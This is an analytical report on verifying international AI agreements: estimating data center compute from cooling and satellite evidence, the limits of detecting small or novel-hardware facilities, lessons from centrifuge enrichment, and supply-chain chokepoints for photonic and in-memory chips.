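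At one of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. A model put the towers' total cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which is equivalent to about 212 megawatts of cooling under standard conversions. Both figures describe how much heat the towers could remove, and the computers may produce much less. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the computing equipment in each building at 79 megawatts. Spare towers might explain the difference.

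Manufacturers' specifications suggest that a site's true cooling capacity could be twice the model's estimate, or half of it. The errors have been smaller in practice. Where Epoch AI could compare the model's estimate with another figure, such as one based on a known number of chips, the estimate was between 77% and 118% of that figure. But Epoch AI had tuned the model using such figures, so it may be less accurate at unfamiliar sites.

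Mistaking one type of cooling for another causes larger errors. Epoch AI once mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, far too high for a building of that size. Comparing several sources helps catch such mistakes. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, estimates from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

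As of December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. Coverage was about 15% when the project began with 13 US sites, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025).

These percentages don't measure how well the method detects facilities, because Epoch AI deliberately looks for the largest sites, mostly in the United States, and acknowledges that it misses many below 100 megawatts. It also calculates its coverage from its own estimates of chip sales. If those estimates leave out a manufacturer, its chips would not count toward the world total, so a data center full of them would not lower the apparent coverage.

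### Why smaller facilities are harder to find

Most of the companies in Epoch AI's database are not trying to avoid attention, but an international agreement would have to deal with operators who don't declare their facilities. In their July 2026 paper, Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcing such an agreement into three tasks: stopping monitored chips from breaking the rules, bringing all new chips under monitoring, and finding existing chips that nobody monitors. They then ask what happens as violations require less compute.

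If a violation takes fewer chips, authorities can still watch each known chip just as well, but they have to watch more operators. As a last resort, they could shut down a monitored facility or halt the production of new chips. They have no similar option for a facility they haven't found. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden facilities fails first, because small facilities leave fewer traces and look more like ordinary buildings.

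They work through three sizes, assuming about one kilowatt for each H100-equivalent:

| Computing capacity | Power | Typical cooling | Where similar equipment or loads occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Large buildings, heavy industry, cryptocurrency mines |
| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
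| 100 H100-equivalents | 100 kW | Packaged air conditioning | Millions of ordinary commercial sites |

The largest of the three facilities stands out because its cooling is unusually large for its building. It would fit into about 2,000 square meters, and only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A facility with 1,000 H100-equivalents has chillers that are not unusual for a building of its size. A facility with 100 H100-equivalents fits inside a 12-meter container and uses a kind of cooling found on 43% of US commercial buildings.

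Electricity records become less useful in the same way. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts. That is few enough to check one by one, although the estimate is probably too low. The same estimate gives 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 100 kilowatts, not counting other businesses that use as much electricity.

Sales records set a rough limit on how many AI chips could be hidden. Of the 20.2 million AI chips produced, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for, and no hidden cluster could be larger than that. But the limit covers only chips from the companies in Epoch AI's data, so a new manufacturer could make it meaningless.

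All of this assumes that nobody is hiding the facility. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out undetected sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think hiding a site at the upper end of that range would be difficult.

### The 10-megawatt detection floor

A method's detection floor is the size of the smallest facility it finds reliably. Koopmanschap and Barten put the floor for satellite images at about 10 megawatts, based on one small analysis from 2025. In that analysis, Joshua Clymer tested a program for recognizing data centers. It found every data center in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts and included a small university cluster.

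Four sites are too few to establish a minimum size for detection. A classifier that found half of all small data centers would still miss all four about 6% of the time. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so detection could start to fail anywhere in that range.

Cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts, which gives the 10-megawatt figure some independent support. Koopmanschap and Barten say the analysis shows that detection is possible at 10 megawatts but does not rule out detection below that. Intelligence agencies may have better methods than public researchers.

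Searching a whole country is also harder than recognizing data centers in a test. Suppose a country has a million buildings large enough to check, and ten of them are undeclared data centers. A program that found all ten but wrongly flagged 1% of the others would produce about 10,000 false alarms. Investigators would need permits, sales records or informants to narrow the list. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) predicts that satellite and aerial images, including infrared ones, will be especially useful when combined with inspections of suspect sites.

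### False positives and unusual hardware

Cryptocurrency mines are the most obvious source of false alarms, because they are buildings full of computers that run around the clock and need the same substations and cooling as AI data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten cite US government figures for 137 mines, which average 75 megawatts each. The mines' combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts is about two-thirds of the power of all the computing equipment in Epoch AI's database.

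SatVu's thermal image from Texas shows a bitcoin mine. The company didn't identify the facility, but *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* notes that the town in the image, Rockdale, is home to a 700-megawatt mine, considered the largest in the country. The image shows which parts of the facility were running, but the heat from a chiller doesn't reveal whether the machines inside were mining bitcoin or training a model. Satellites are also unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from ordinary ones, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

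Sensors near a suspect building can pick up vibrations from its compressors and fans. Koopmanschap and Barten regard them as a way to confirm a suspicion rather than to search for facilities. The sensors would work with any chip that needed mechanical cooling, but they couldn't identify the chip.

New hardware could make some of the usual signs of a large AI facility less reliable, even if it used as much power as GPUs. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious fans outside, yet each can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as operators pack more power into the same space. Chips that spread their heat over a larger area could reverse that trend.

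Analysts search electricity records for a high load that stays nearly flat day and night, and this pattern might also change. A neuromorphic chip does little when no signal arrives, so a data center that used such chips to answer questions might draw much less power while its customers slept. Its load would then look more like an ordinary business's. Training on such chips, if it became possible, would probably still produce a steady load because the data arrive continuously.

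Cryogenic computers would be more conspicuous. Superconducting chips lose very little energy as heat, but many designs work only at about 4 kelvin, four degrees above absolute zero. The least power that a refrigerator needs to remove one watt of heat is

(T_outside − T_chip) / T_chip

with both temperatures in kelvin. At an outside temperature of 300 kelvin this comes to 74 watts, and real machines need several times more. Chips that released 10 kilowatts would therefore need at least 740 kilowatts of refrigeration power, all of which would also leave the building as heat. The site would need helium compressors and storage tanks, which few buildings have. Particle accelerators and some laboratories use similar equipment, but there are far fewer of them than there are hotels with chillers. A search program trained on pictures of GPU data centers might not recognize the equipment, so analysts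 would have to know what to look for.

### From megawatts to operations

Cooling equipment and heat show how much power a facility uses, or could use, but not how much it can compute. To estimate computing capacity from power, Epoch AI divides the power of the computing equipment by the power needed for each chip, including its share of the servers and network, and multiplies the result by the chip's peak speed. The power per chip and the peak speed both depend on the type of chip, which satellite images can't show.

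Unless a company reveals which chips it uses, Epoch AI infers them from who owns the site and when it opened, assuming that chips go into service about three months after they are sold. For example, a Microsoft data center that opened by the second quarter of 2025 probably contains Nvidia's B200, and a Google one from early 2026 probably contains two generations of TPU.

Google's Omaha site shows how much depends on this step. It has three buildings in operation, and Epoch AI expects two more. Each has 79 megawatts of computing equipment:

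| Building | Start of operation | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 40,000 | 510 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 48,000 | 610 |
| 3 | June 2026 | 111,000 | 1,400 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projected) | 304,000 | 3,800 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projected) | 401,000 | 5,100 |

Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* projects that the fifth building will have ten times the computing capacity of the first with the same power. Operators can also put new chips into an old building, which may change little on the outside. Epoch AI can make these estimates because Google's chips are well documented and it knows roughly when Google installs each generation. It would have no such information about a secret photonic processor.

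A government that found an unfamiliar 10-megawatt site would assume that it held about 10,000 H100-equivalents, at one kilowatt each. If the whole system, not only its multipliers, were ten times as efficient as an H100 system, the site would hold 100,000. At a hundred times the efficiency, it would hold a million, nearly as many as Colossus 2. These errors would be much larger than Epoch AI's usual error in estimating power, which is a factor of 1.4 or less.

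An operator could also use the same gains to shrink the facility. With a tenfold gain, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would look like a hospital or hotel, and with a hundredfold gain it could pass for almost any commercial building. The detection floor would still be 10 megawatts, but much more computing could be done below it.

A cautious government could assume that every unexplained site contains the most efficient hardware known, and calculate the largest computing capacity that the site's power allows. This would avoid underestimates as long as nobody had secretly built more efficient hardware. But it would also make many harmless sites look dangerous, including cryptocurrency mines and data centers full of old chips, so inspectors would have more places to visit. Requiring declared sites to report the type and number of their chips would remove most of the guesswork about them,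 but inspectors would have to enter undeclared sites to learn what hardware they contain.

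## How centrifuges made uranium enrichment harder to detect

Uranium enrichment has already gone through a change in technology like the one compute governance might face. In the 1940s, enriching uranium took some of the largest industrial plants in the world. By the 1960s, gas centrifuges could do this in an ordinary building, and several countries ran centrifuge programs for years before foreign governments found out.

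### Two ways to separate uranium

Natural uranium consists almost entirely of two isotopes, atoms with nearly identical chemistry but slightly different weights. The useful one, uranium-235, makes up less than 1%. Enrichment raises that share to 3–5% for a reactor and about 90% for a bomb, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Centrifuges and Nuclear Weapon Proliferation*.

The older method, gaseous diffusion, pushes a uranium gas through porous barriers, which the lighter molecules pass through slightly more easily. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) explains that each step multiplies the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by at most 1.004. Making bomb-grade uranium from natural uranium requires raising that ratio about 1,200-fold, which takes at least 1,800 steps. A centrifuge spins the gas so fast that the heavier molecules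 collect near the wall. Each centrifuge step multiplies the ratio by 1.2 to 1.5, so 30 to 40 steps are enough.

The separative work unit (SWU) measures how much separating a plant does. It depends on the amount of uranium and on how far the plant separates it, whatever the machine, much as a FLOP count describes a calculation without describing the chip. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programs, treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as roughly enough for a bomb, according to Acton, in *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology*. Producing that much takes about 5,000 SWU. A plant that did so every year would need

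average power = 5,000 SWU × energy per SWU / 8,760 hours

Gaseous diffusion is usually put at about 2,500 kilowatt-hours per separative work unit (SWU), and modern centrifuges at about 50. Basic centrifuges use more. Scaling up a small covert plant that Wood and colleagues describe suggests that a centrifuge plant producing 5,000 SWU a year would need around 200 kilowatts.

| | Gaseous diffusion | Gas centrifuge |
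|---|---|---|
| Steps from natural to bomb-grade uranium | At least 1,800 | 30 to 40 |
| Energy per SWU | 2,500 kWh | 50 kWh (modern) |
| Average power for one weapon a year | 1.4 MW | 30 kW (modern), perhaps 200 kW (basic) |
| Power per square meter of floor | 10,000 W | 160 W |

The 1.4 megawatts for diffusion is well under the 10 megawatts at which satellite searches for data centers seem to become reliable, so energy per SWU can't be the only reason diffusion plants were conspicuous. Small plants were also hard to build because diffusion took so many steps, each needing pumps and barriers. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes the wartime diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, as a U-shaped row of four-story buildings half a mile long, beside what became the world's largest steam power station.

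Milan's *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) quotes Scott Kemp, an MIT nuclear engineer and former State Department adviser, on how much smaller a centrifuge plant can be than Oak Ridge's diffusion plant. The Oak Ridge plant employed up to 12,000 people and covered 44 acres. A centrifuge plant able to supply one bomb a year would need a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians, fit in a school cafeteria, and run on one diesel generator.

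Kemp adds that the diffusion plant used almost three times as much electricity as Detroit by 1945, but that comparison probably covers the whole Oak Ridge complex. The American Physical Society's *Kilowatts to Kilotons* reports that most of the site's electricity went to a different process, electromagnetic separation, which used 1.6 billion kilowatt-hours in 21 months, an average of about 100 megawatts.

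### Kemp's case against supply controls

While diffusion was the only practical method, enrichment seemed a minor proliferation risk. *Uranium Enrichment and Nuclear Weapon Proliferation* (Krass, 1983) describes the earlier assumption that only the richest industrial countries could afford it. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) argues that centrifuges removed this barrier and that controls on technology can no longer stop a determined state.

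His evidence is the history of centrifuge programs in 20 countries, which he also describes in a chapter of Sokolski's *Moving Beyond Pretense* (2014). Seventeen of the countries began with simple machines that export controls do not effectively restrict, and 14 developed them to a level adequate for weapons without foreign help. The American and British programs of 1960 never had more than 15 technical staff each, and took about 15 months to reach a design ready for mass production. Australia's program, the slowest, took almost six years with at most six people. Export controls mainly cover specialized goods, and basic centrifuges need few of those. Broader rules can also block ordinary goods, but only after someone has discovered the program.

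The 14 countries had published research to build on, though. Between 1958 and 1960, the US government published reports by Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer who had worked on the Soviet centrifuge as a prisoner of war. American officials doubted the design's potential. They soon changed their minds and persuaded Western research programs to classify their work, but the reports had already spread. Within a decade, nine countries had working centrifuge programs.

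Detection is the second part of Kemp's argument. A centrifuge plant uses about as much power per square meter as a restaurant, so infrared images don't reveal it. Most of its pipes run below atmospheric pressure, and so little gas leaks out that instruments can't detect it more than a few kilometers away. The record of intelligence agencies, as Kemp and Wood and colleagues describe it, is poor:

| Country | How long the program stayed hidden | How it came to light |
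|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 34 years after its first large plant opened | Russia told the United States |
| China | Uncertain for almost two decades | An informant's tip in the 1970s, which US analysts could not confirm |
| Iraq | About four years | Iraq disclosed it to inspectors in 1991, after the Gulf War |
| Libya | About 16 years | Its purchases from a smuggling network |
| Iran | Up to six years from intelligence agencies, over 15 from the public | Intelligence, then a disclosure by non-government sources in 2002 |

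### What the critics can answer

Some secret programs were discovered, often because they bought parts or advice abroad. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had stolen centrifuge designs from a Dutch contractor, ran the smuggling network that supplied Libya. Intelligence agencies were watching him, so his customers exposed themselves by dealing with him. Kemp accepts this, and also thinks that Khan's incomplete drawings of a difficult machine slowed his customers down. But programs with foreign suppliers are easier to find, so the known cases may make detection look better than it is.

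Critics also dispute how much the countries of most concern could have done alone. *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation*, a presentation, says that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea could not make centrifuges themselves and relied on foreign procurement. Kemp replies that several of them had begun their own programs before they received help. But beginning a program is much easier than completing one, and he concedes in MIT News' *3 Questions* that weak institutions held back Libya and possibly Iraq. Some of his clearest examples of success, including the American and British programs, come from countries with strong engineering traditions.

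Kemp thinks a basic centrifuge plant might have cost as little as $20 million in 2014, while Acton puts the cost of developing enrichment on a meaningful scale at a few hundred million dollars or more. Most governments could afford either sum, but the higher one would be too much for many smaller groups.

Inspections have also changed. Until 1991, IAEA inspectors mostly checked that no uranium or plutonium had gone missing from declared sites. After the discovery of Iraq's secret program, the agency wrote a new model agreement, the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors access to other places at short notice. By 2014, 118 of the 184 countries that had promised not to acquire nuclear weapons had such an agreement in force. The agency also began using satellite images, public records and intelligence from member states.

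The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which the United States left in 2018, let inspectors monitor uranium mines and the production of centrifuge parts. In 2008, Wood and colleagues had similarly proposed that inspectors track uranium gas before it is enriched, because even a hidden plant needs a supply of it. But Acton thinks undeclared sites, especially small centrifuge plants, are almost certainly the IAEA's biggest technical challenge.

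Even so, few countries have acquired nuclear weapons. *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* counts two new nuclear powers in the late Cold War, and no net increase between its end and 2014. Kemp argues that most countries that could build a bomb chose not to because they valued their ties with the rest of the world more, so he would not credit technology controls. He thinks policy should focus on why governments want weapons. Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, notes that American experts have argued about this since 1945 and doubts that one article will settle it.

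### A license without an assessment

The United States had a chance to apply the lesson of the Zippe reports when a company proposed to enrich uranium with lasers. General Electric acquired the rights to the Australian Silex process in 2006, and in 2009 its joint venture with Hitachi applied for a license to build a commercial plant. The company advertised that the plant would be smaller than a centrifuge plant and use less energy. Acton points out that, if so, a secret plant of this kind might also be harder to detect.

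The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the agency that licenses American nuclear plants, granted the license in September 2012 without examining that possibility. It considered only whether the company could protect classified information, and held that other parts of the government were responsible for everything else. The executive branch and Congress as a whole ignored the issue. Among those with detailed knowledge of the process, only the company tried to assess the risk. Its assessment was reportedly seven pages long, including three pages of author biographies.

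The Congressional Research Service had concluded in March 2012 that the commission could reasonably require such assessments under existing law. The American Physical Society petitioned the commission to require them for all new enrichment and reprocessing plants, and the commission refused in June 2013. Acton doesn't say that the commission should have rejected the plant. He thinks the costs and benefits were hard to judge, partly because denying the license might have sent the technology to another country. More than three years after getting the license, the company still hadn't decided whether to build.

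A new AI chip could reach the market with even less scrutiny than a nuclear plant receives. An American company can design a photonic processor and sell it in the United States without seeking permission, while a nuclear plant needs a license, which gives officials a chance to ask about the wider consequences.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

In an appendix to their 2024 paper, Sastry and colleagues compare AI training with uranium enrichment, matching chips to centrifuges and data centers to enrichment plants. Both technologies need large investments, have civilian and harmful uses, and have measurable features that a rule could refer to. They find the comparison encouraging because nuclear controls have helped keep the number of nuclear powers low. Chips look easier to control in one respect, since some steps in chipmaking depend on a single company, while each of the dual-use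 goods on nuclear exporters' lists has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

The analogy between nuclear material and AI chips breaks down in several ways. Chips aren't radioactive, so radiation detectors at ports can't find them. A bomb design is of little use without nuclear material, whereas anyone with moderate skill can run a model whose weights are public. The uranium-235 that enters an enrichment plant must come out again in the product or the waste, so inspectors can look for a shortfall. Computation leaves no such balance to check, so inspectors can only count the machines.

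The move from diffusion to centrifuges cut the energy needed per separative work unit (SWU), the standard measure of enrichment effort, about fiftyfold, which made enrichment harder to detect. AI training has had a similar gain in energy efficiency. Over ten years, better chips and lower-precision arithmetic cut the power needed for a given amount of training nearly a hundredfold. Another gain of that size could hide a training run that is detectable today.

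A centrifuge plant is hard to detect partly because no part of it gives off much heat, but a small computing cluster would not have that advantage. A data center with 10,000 H100-equivalents in 2,000 square meters uses 5,000 watts per square meter, much closer to the figure for a diffusion plant, and a 100-kilowatt cluster in a shipping container is nearly as hot for its size. Such a cluster escapes notice because so many businesses use 100 kilowatts. Close-up thermal images might still reveal it once investigators had a reason to look, but they would be less likely to reveal a centrifuge plant.

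The biggest difference between uranium enrichment and AI development is how much output the owner wants. One bomb a year takes about 5,000 SWU, so a government that wants only a few bombs has no reason to build a plant the size of Oak Ridge. Leading AI developers keep buying more computation, so their data centers have grown despite the efficiency gains. The centrifuge precedent is therefore weak evidence about whether governments will be able to find the largest developers.

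The centrifuge comparison is much more relevant to a rule that aims to keep everyone below a fixed level of capability, such as the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations. AI may be harder to control than uranium under such a rule, because the separative work needed to enrich uranium for a bomb has stayed about the same, while better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed for a given capability.

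Such a rule also can't rely on restricting access to the best machines. Nuclear Engineering International's *tracking the technology* reports that the capacity of centrifuges made by Urenco, a European consortium, rose from 1 separative work unit (SWU) a year or less to nearly 100 by 2004. A country that wanted one bomb could use thousands of basic centrifuges instead. Similarly, export controls on the most advanced chips can preserve a lead, but a developer with a fixed goal may manage with older or less conventional hardware.

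Controls on one technology can encourage people to pursue another. To make plutonium harder to obtain, the United States promoted reactors that were poor at producing it for weapons. Those reactors ran on enriched uranium, which gave more countries a legitimate reason to want centrifuges. The Chinese executives who described photonic chips as a way around American export controls were responding to a similar incentive.

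Basic centrifuges spread because building them required no special factory. The American and British engineers who worked on them in 1960 had metalworking tools like those in a college workshop, and the British hired milkmen to assemble parts. No AI chip is nearly as easy to make. Even ACCEL, the Chinese photonic chip made with decades-old technology, came from one of the country's main chipmakers.

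Kemp's conclusion that supply controls fail would apply to AI if the danger came from a fixed level of capability and many ordinary factories could make hardware good enough to reach it. If the level were fixed but few factories could make the hardware, small data centers would still be hard to find, but governments could track the chips from the factory, as inspectors in Iran tracked uranium from the mine. They would have to start before the new chips were widespread. American officials persuaded other Western countries to classify centrifuge designs too late, after the Zippe reports were already in circulation.

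## Whether new hardware would disperse the supply chain or create new chokepoints

Inspectors can follow AI chips from the factory only if few factories make them and the governments responsible for those factories cooperate. Today's chips mostly meet both conditions, because their scarcest inputs come from a handful of companies in countries that work with the United States. Chips that compute with light or inside memory would need additional inputs, some of which come from very few suppliers, but several of those suppliers are Chinese or manufacture in China.

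Nobody makes photonic processors in large numbers yet, so the best evidence about their supply chain comes from optical interconnects, the links that carry data between digital chips. Both technologies need light sources, photonic components and very precise packaging, though a processor would use them in different proportions.

### A test for a usable chokepoint

An input gives a government a usable chokepoint if it meets five conditions:

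1. Only a few companies supply it.
2. Buyers have no near substitute.
3. A new supplier would need years to match the existing ones.
4. Authorities can trace the product to its users.
5. The suppliers operate in a state that is willing to restrict it.

ASML's EUV lithography machines meet all five. They have no competitor or substitute, each is about the size of a bus and therefore easy to track, and the Netherlands does not let ASML sell them to China. Few other inputs meet all five. Even a very scarce input can be useless for governance if it fits in a pocket, or if the country that makes it doesn't want to restrict it.

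### Lasers and indium phosphide

A photonic processor needs a light source, and silicon barely emits any light. The lasers in fast fiber-optic links are made from indium phosphide, a crystal that can generate and guide light. Manufacturers grow the crystal, slice it into wafers (also called substrates) and build the lasers on top.

AXT and Japan's Sumitomo Electric make almost 80% of indium phosphide wafers, and JX Advanced Metals makes around 10%, according to *China's control over indium phosphide exports threatens AI data centre rollout* (Chen, Mo and colleagues, 2026). A new plant usually takes two to three years to start production, and laser makers test a new supplier's wafers at length before they switch.

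China has required export licenses for indium phosphide since February 2025. According to Zhou's *The Material Crunch* (2026), the rules also cover the production technology and some of the chemicals used in production. The Californian company AXT makes most of its wafers in China, so Beijing controls where it can ship them. AXT's Chinese subsidiary received its first export permits in June 2025. Semiconductor Today reports that AXT's quarterly indium phosphide sales rose from $3.8 million in early 2025 to $13.6 million in early 2026. Over the same year, North America's share of AXT's total revenue fell from 6% to 1%.

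The price of a six-inch indium phosphide wafer rose 250%, to $5,000. In May 2026 the chief executive of Coherent, an American laser maker, joined President Trump's delegation to Beijing, partly to complain about delayed licenses. Suppliers cited in *Long-term contracts tie up InP capacity due to data center optics demand* (Liu, 2026) say China has since eased some of its controls on wafers, but data center demand for lasers is so high that a severe shortage persists. *Inside the indium phosphide squeeze and the optical boom* (Uko, 2026) still described supply as tightly constrained in late November.

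Beijing may extend its control to raw indium. China produces about 70% of the world's supply. The metal is not on China's control list, but Cefai reports in *China tightens indium export checks as AI demand increases* that Chinese customs asked a European buyer in 2026 to name the end users and their locations. A government would need that kind of information to track AI hardware. The United States has sought offers to stockpile up to 403 tons of indium over three years.

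Indium phosphide is a chokepoint for companies that build fiber-optic links, but it would be a much weaker one for photonic computing, which would need very little of it. Matching a cluster of 20,000 H100s would take about 305,000 of Lightmatter's photonic processors, each using 1.6 watts of light. If one laser supplies 0.1 watts and takes up a square millimeter of wafer, the processors would need about 4.9 million lasers, which would fit on roughly 280 six-inch wafers. At $5,000 each, the wafers would cost $1.4 million and fill a dozen standard boxes. Export licensing can slow an industry that buys wafers in bulk, but a government that wanted a few hundred could probably smuggle them or make its own.

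A photonic processor might not need indium phosphide. Fiber links use it because their light has to travel far, but light inside a computer travels only centimeters. Microsoft's experimental optical computer uses LEDs, and some designs could use gallium arsenide lasers. These alternatives would still depend to some extent on China, which also requires licenses for gallium exports. Compound Semiconductor's *The quiet war beneath our electronic chips* (2026) reports that Beijing announced that rule in July 2023 with less than a month's notice, and that European gallium prices rose nearly 20% in the first week.

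Western and Japanese companies have a stronger position in finished lasers. Counterpoint Research's *Innolight, Coherent, Lumentum* (2026) lists Lumentum, Coherent and Mitsubishi Electric as the main sources for Chinese buyers. *磷化铟，再发预警* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that two companies make most of the fastest lasers with built-in modulators. It also reports that Taiwan dominates the advanced form of epitaxy, the step in which manufacturers grow thin crystal layers on a wafer. Lumentum has sold its entire output through 2028.

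The United States and Japan could therefore restrict lasers, at least for a while. But a photonic processor does its own modulation, so it could use simpler lasers that emit a steady beam. Lasers are also smaller than a grain of rice, so once a distributor has sold a million of them for telecommunications, nobody can easily tell whether some have ended up in a computer.

### Modulators and photonic foundries

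A modulator changes the brightness or phase of light to represent a number. Some of the fastest use a thin film of lithium niobate, a crystal whose optical properties change with the applied voltage. Lithium niobate is unlikely to become a chokepoint, because designers can use other materials. The Chinese company Eoptolink, for example, has introduced its latest optical modules in lithium niobate, silicon and indium phosphide versions, according to Wallstreetcn's *FCC靴子落地，国产光模块可以松一口气了？* (2026).

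Most designs for photonic chips rely on silicon photonics, which uses ordinary chipmaking methods to form channels for light in silicon. TSMC and the American company GlobalFoundries are the leading contract manufacturers of these chips, which Wallstreetcn considers a weak point for Chinese companies. A foundry also sees every design it manufactures, so it could recognize an order for a large photonic processor and report it.

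This lead is less secure than TSMC's lead in digital chips because it comes much more from experience with low-loss light channels and testing than from machines that competitors cannot buy. To catch up, a Chinese foundry would need engineers, time and customers, but not EUV lithography.

### Packaging and the draft ban on Chinese transceivers

Manufacturers then have to join the lasers, optical fibers and chips with extreme precision, in large numbers and at low cost. Chinese companies are best at this. Their main product is the optical transceiver, a module at each end of a fiber that converts electrical signals into light and back. AI data centers need them because passive copper cables become impractical beyond a meter or two at the highest speeds, as Tom's Hardware's *How optical interconnects and silicon photonics emerged as AI's next hot commodity* (2026) explains.

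Estimates of China's share of the optical transceiver market depend on what is counted. Martindale (2026), in *FCC proposes import ban on Chinese optical transceivers*, puts it at 56% globally. Counterpoint Research estimates that Chinese manufacturers sell almost two-thirds of the modules and earn about 60% of the revenue. The market research firm Cignal AI (2026) estimates that the Chinese company Innolight took in $2.6 billion in the first quarter of 2026, or 34% of all spending on optical components for data centers. Innolight does more than 60% of its business with large American cloud companies.

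In August 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump administration drafting ban on Chinese data center devices, sources say* that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecommunications regulator, was preparing to bar imports of new Chinese transceiver models. The ban was meant to keep Chinese companies from stealing data, planting malware or disrupting service in American data centers. Officials hoped to publish the measure by the end of the year, but Reuters' four unnamed sources said the FCC could still change or abandon it.

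Cignal AI doubts that the ban will happen. It also doubts the security argument, because a transceiver only converts signals and has no outside connection of its own. The FCC had already adopted a separate order in July, which covers devices with certain components from companies on the FCC's list of security threats. *China optical transceivers avoid US FCC curbs as NPO, CPO battle* (Lee and Cheng, 2026) reports that Chinese transceivers escaped that order.

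The draft ban concerns the safety of American networks, not limits on AI development, but it prompted analysts to estimate how long the United States would need to replace Chinese packaging. Counterpoint Research thinks Western companies could not take over the volume within 12 to 24 months. Cignal AI expects Fabrinet, the largest contract manufacturer outside the Chinese group, to need years. Both regard assembly capacity as the main obstacle. A country that decided to build hundreds of thousands of photonic processors would face much the same problem, and Chinese companies would start with a large advantage.

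China's position has weaknesses too. Its module makers buy their signal-processing chips from two American companies, Broadcom and Marvell, and most of their best lasers from American and Japanese ones. The industry may also move to co-packaged optics, which put the parts that convert between electrical signals and light in the same package as the digital processor. That would favor TSMC. But Chinese companies are competing for the intermediate step, in which those parts sit just outside the package. Wallstreetcn reports that in April 2026 Google ordered 12 million such modules for its TPU clusters, all from Innolight and Eoptolink.

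Optical modules are harder to trace than GPUs. Innolight, a Chinese supplier, sells outside China under the brand TeraHop and has factories in Southeast Asia. Cignal AI asks whether a TeraHop module assembled in Malaysia, with an American processor and American lasers, would count as Chinese. Suppliers could easily avoid a rule based on the country of manufacture by moving final assembly, so an effective rule would have to cover a company wherever it manufactures. Even that rule might miss joint ventures. TFC Optical, another Chinese supplier, formed one in Singapore in 2026 and holds only 35% of it.

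### Memory cells, converters and digital chips

The materials for in-memory computing don't seem to create a new chokepoint. Many resistive memory cells use hafnium oxide, which digital chipmakers already use as an insulator in transistors. Phase-change memory uses an alloy of germanium, antimony and tellurium. China has required licenses for germanium exports since 2023, but a 50-nanometer film of the alloy covering a 300-millimeter wafer contains only about 3 milligrams of germanium. Export licensing would probably not stop a determined buyer from getting such small amounts.

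Converters between analog and digital signals would probably be a weak chokepoint. Photonic systems run at billions of samples a second, few companies sell separate converters that fast, and export control lists already restrict some of them. But an accelerator needs so many converters that designers build them into the chip, and any company able to design the rest of the chip can probably design the converters too, or license a design.

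The new chips would work alongside digital ones. If a developer still needs leading-edge processors and high-bandwidth memory, today's controls remain mostly effective. How advanced the digital chips must be therefore matters more than the optics. Lightmatter made the electronics of its processor at 12 nanometers, well behind the leading edge. China's SMIC was producing 7-nanometer chips by 2022 with older DUV machines, according to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*.

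For production on the scale of a large data center, the test gives roughly these results:

| Input | Few suppliers | Hard to substitute | Slow to duplicate | Traceable | States best placed to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indium phosphide wafers | Yes | Yes for fiber links, less so for computing | Yes, 2–3 years | Partly | China, Japan |
| High-end lasers | Yes | Partly | Yes | Hardly | United States, Japan |
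| Thin-film lithium niobate | Unclear | No | Unclear | Hardly | Unclear |
| Silicon photonics foundries | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Taiwan, United States |
| Optical packaging | Yes | Partly | Yes, 1–2 years or more | Partly | China |
| Materials for memory cells | No | No | No | No | None |
| Converters | Only as separate parts | No | Partly | Hardly | United States, for separate parts |
| Leading-edge digital chips and memory | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | United States, Taiwan, Netherlands, South Korea |

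Only the digital chips and memory pass on every count, and they are the part of the system that is already under control.

### The worry about older factories

The most serious threat to supply controls is that photonic and analog chips could be made in factories that nobody now tries to restrict. Many countries have factories that work at 90 or 180 nanometers, which is precise enough for photonic components. American controls on chipmaking equipment focus on more advanced tools.

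Old factories could make enough photonic processors for the earlier example, even though larger components mean fewer operations per wafer. The four photonic cores in Lightmatter's processor have a total area of 1,400 square millimeters. The example's 305,000 processors would therefore take up about 427 square meters, or 6,000 standard 300-millimeter wafers if none of the area went to waste. Even if twice as many wafers were needed, a large factory that processes tens of thousands a month could make them in weeks.

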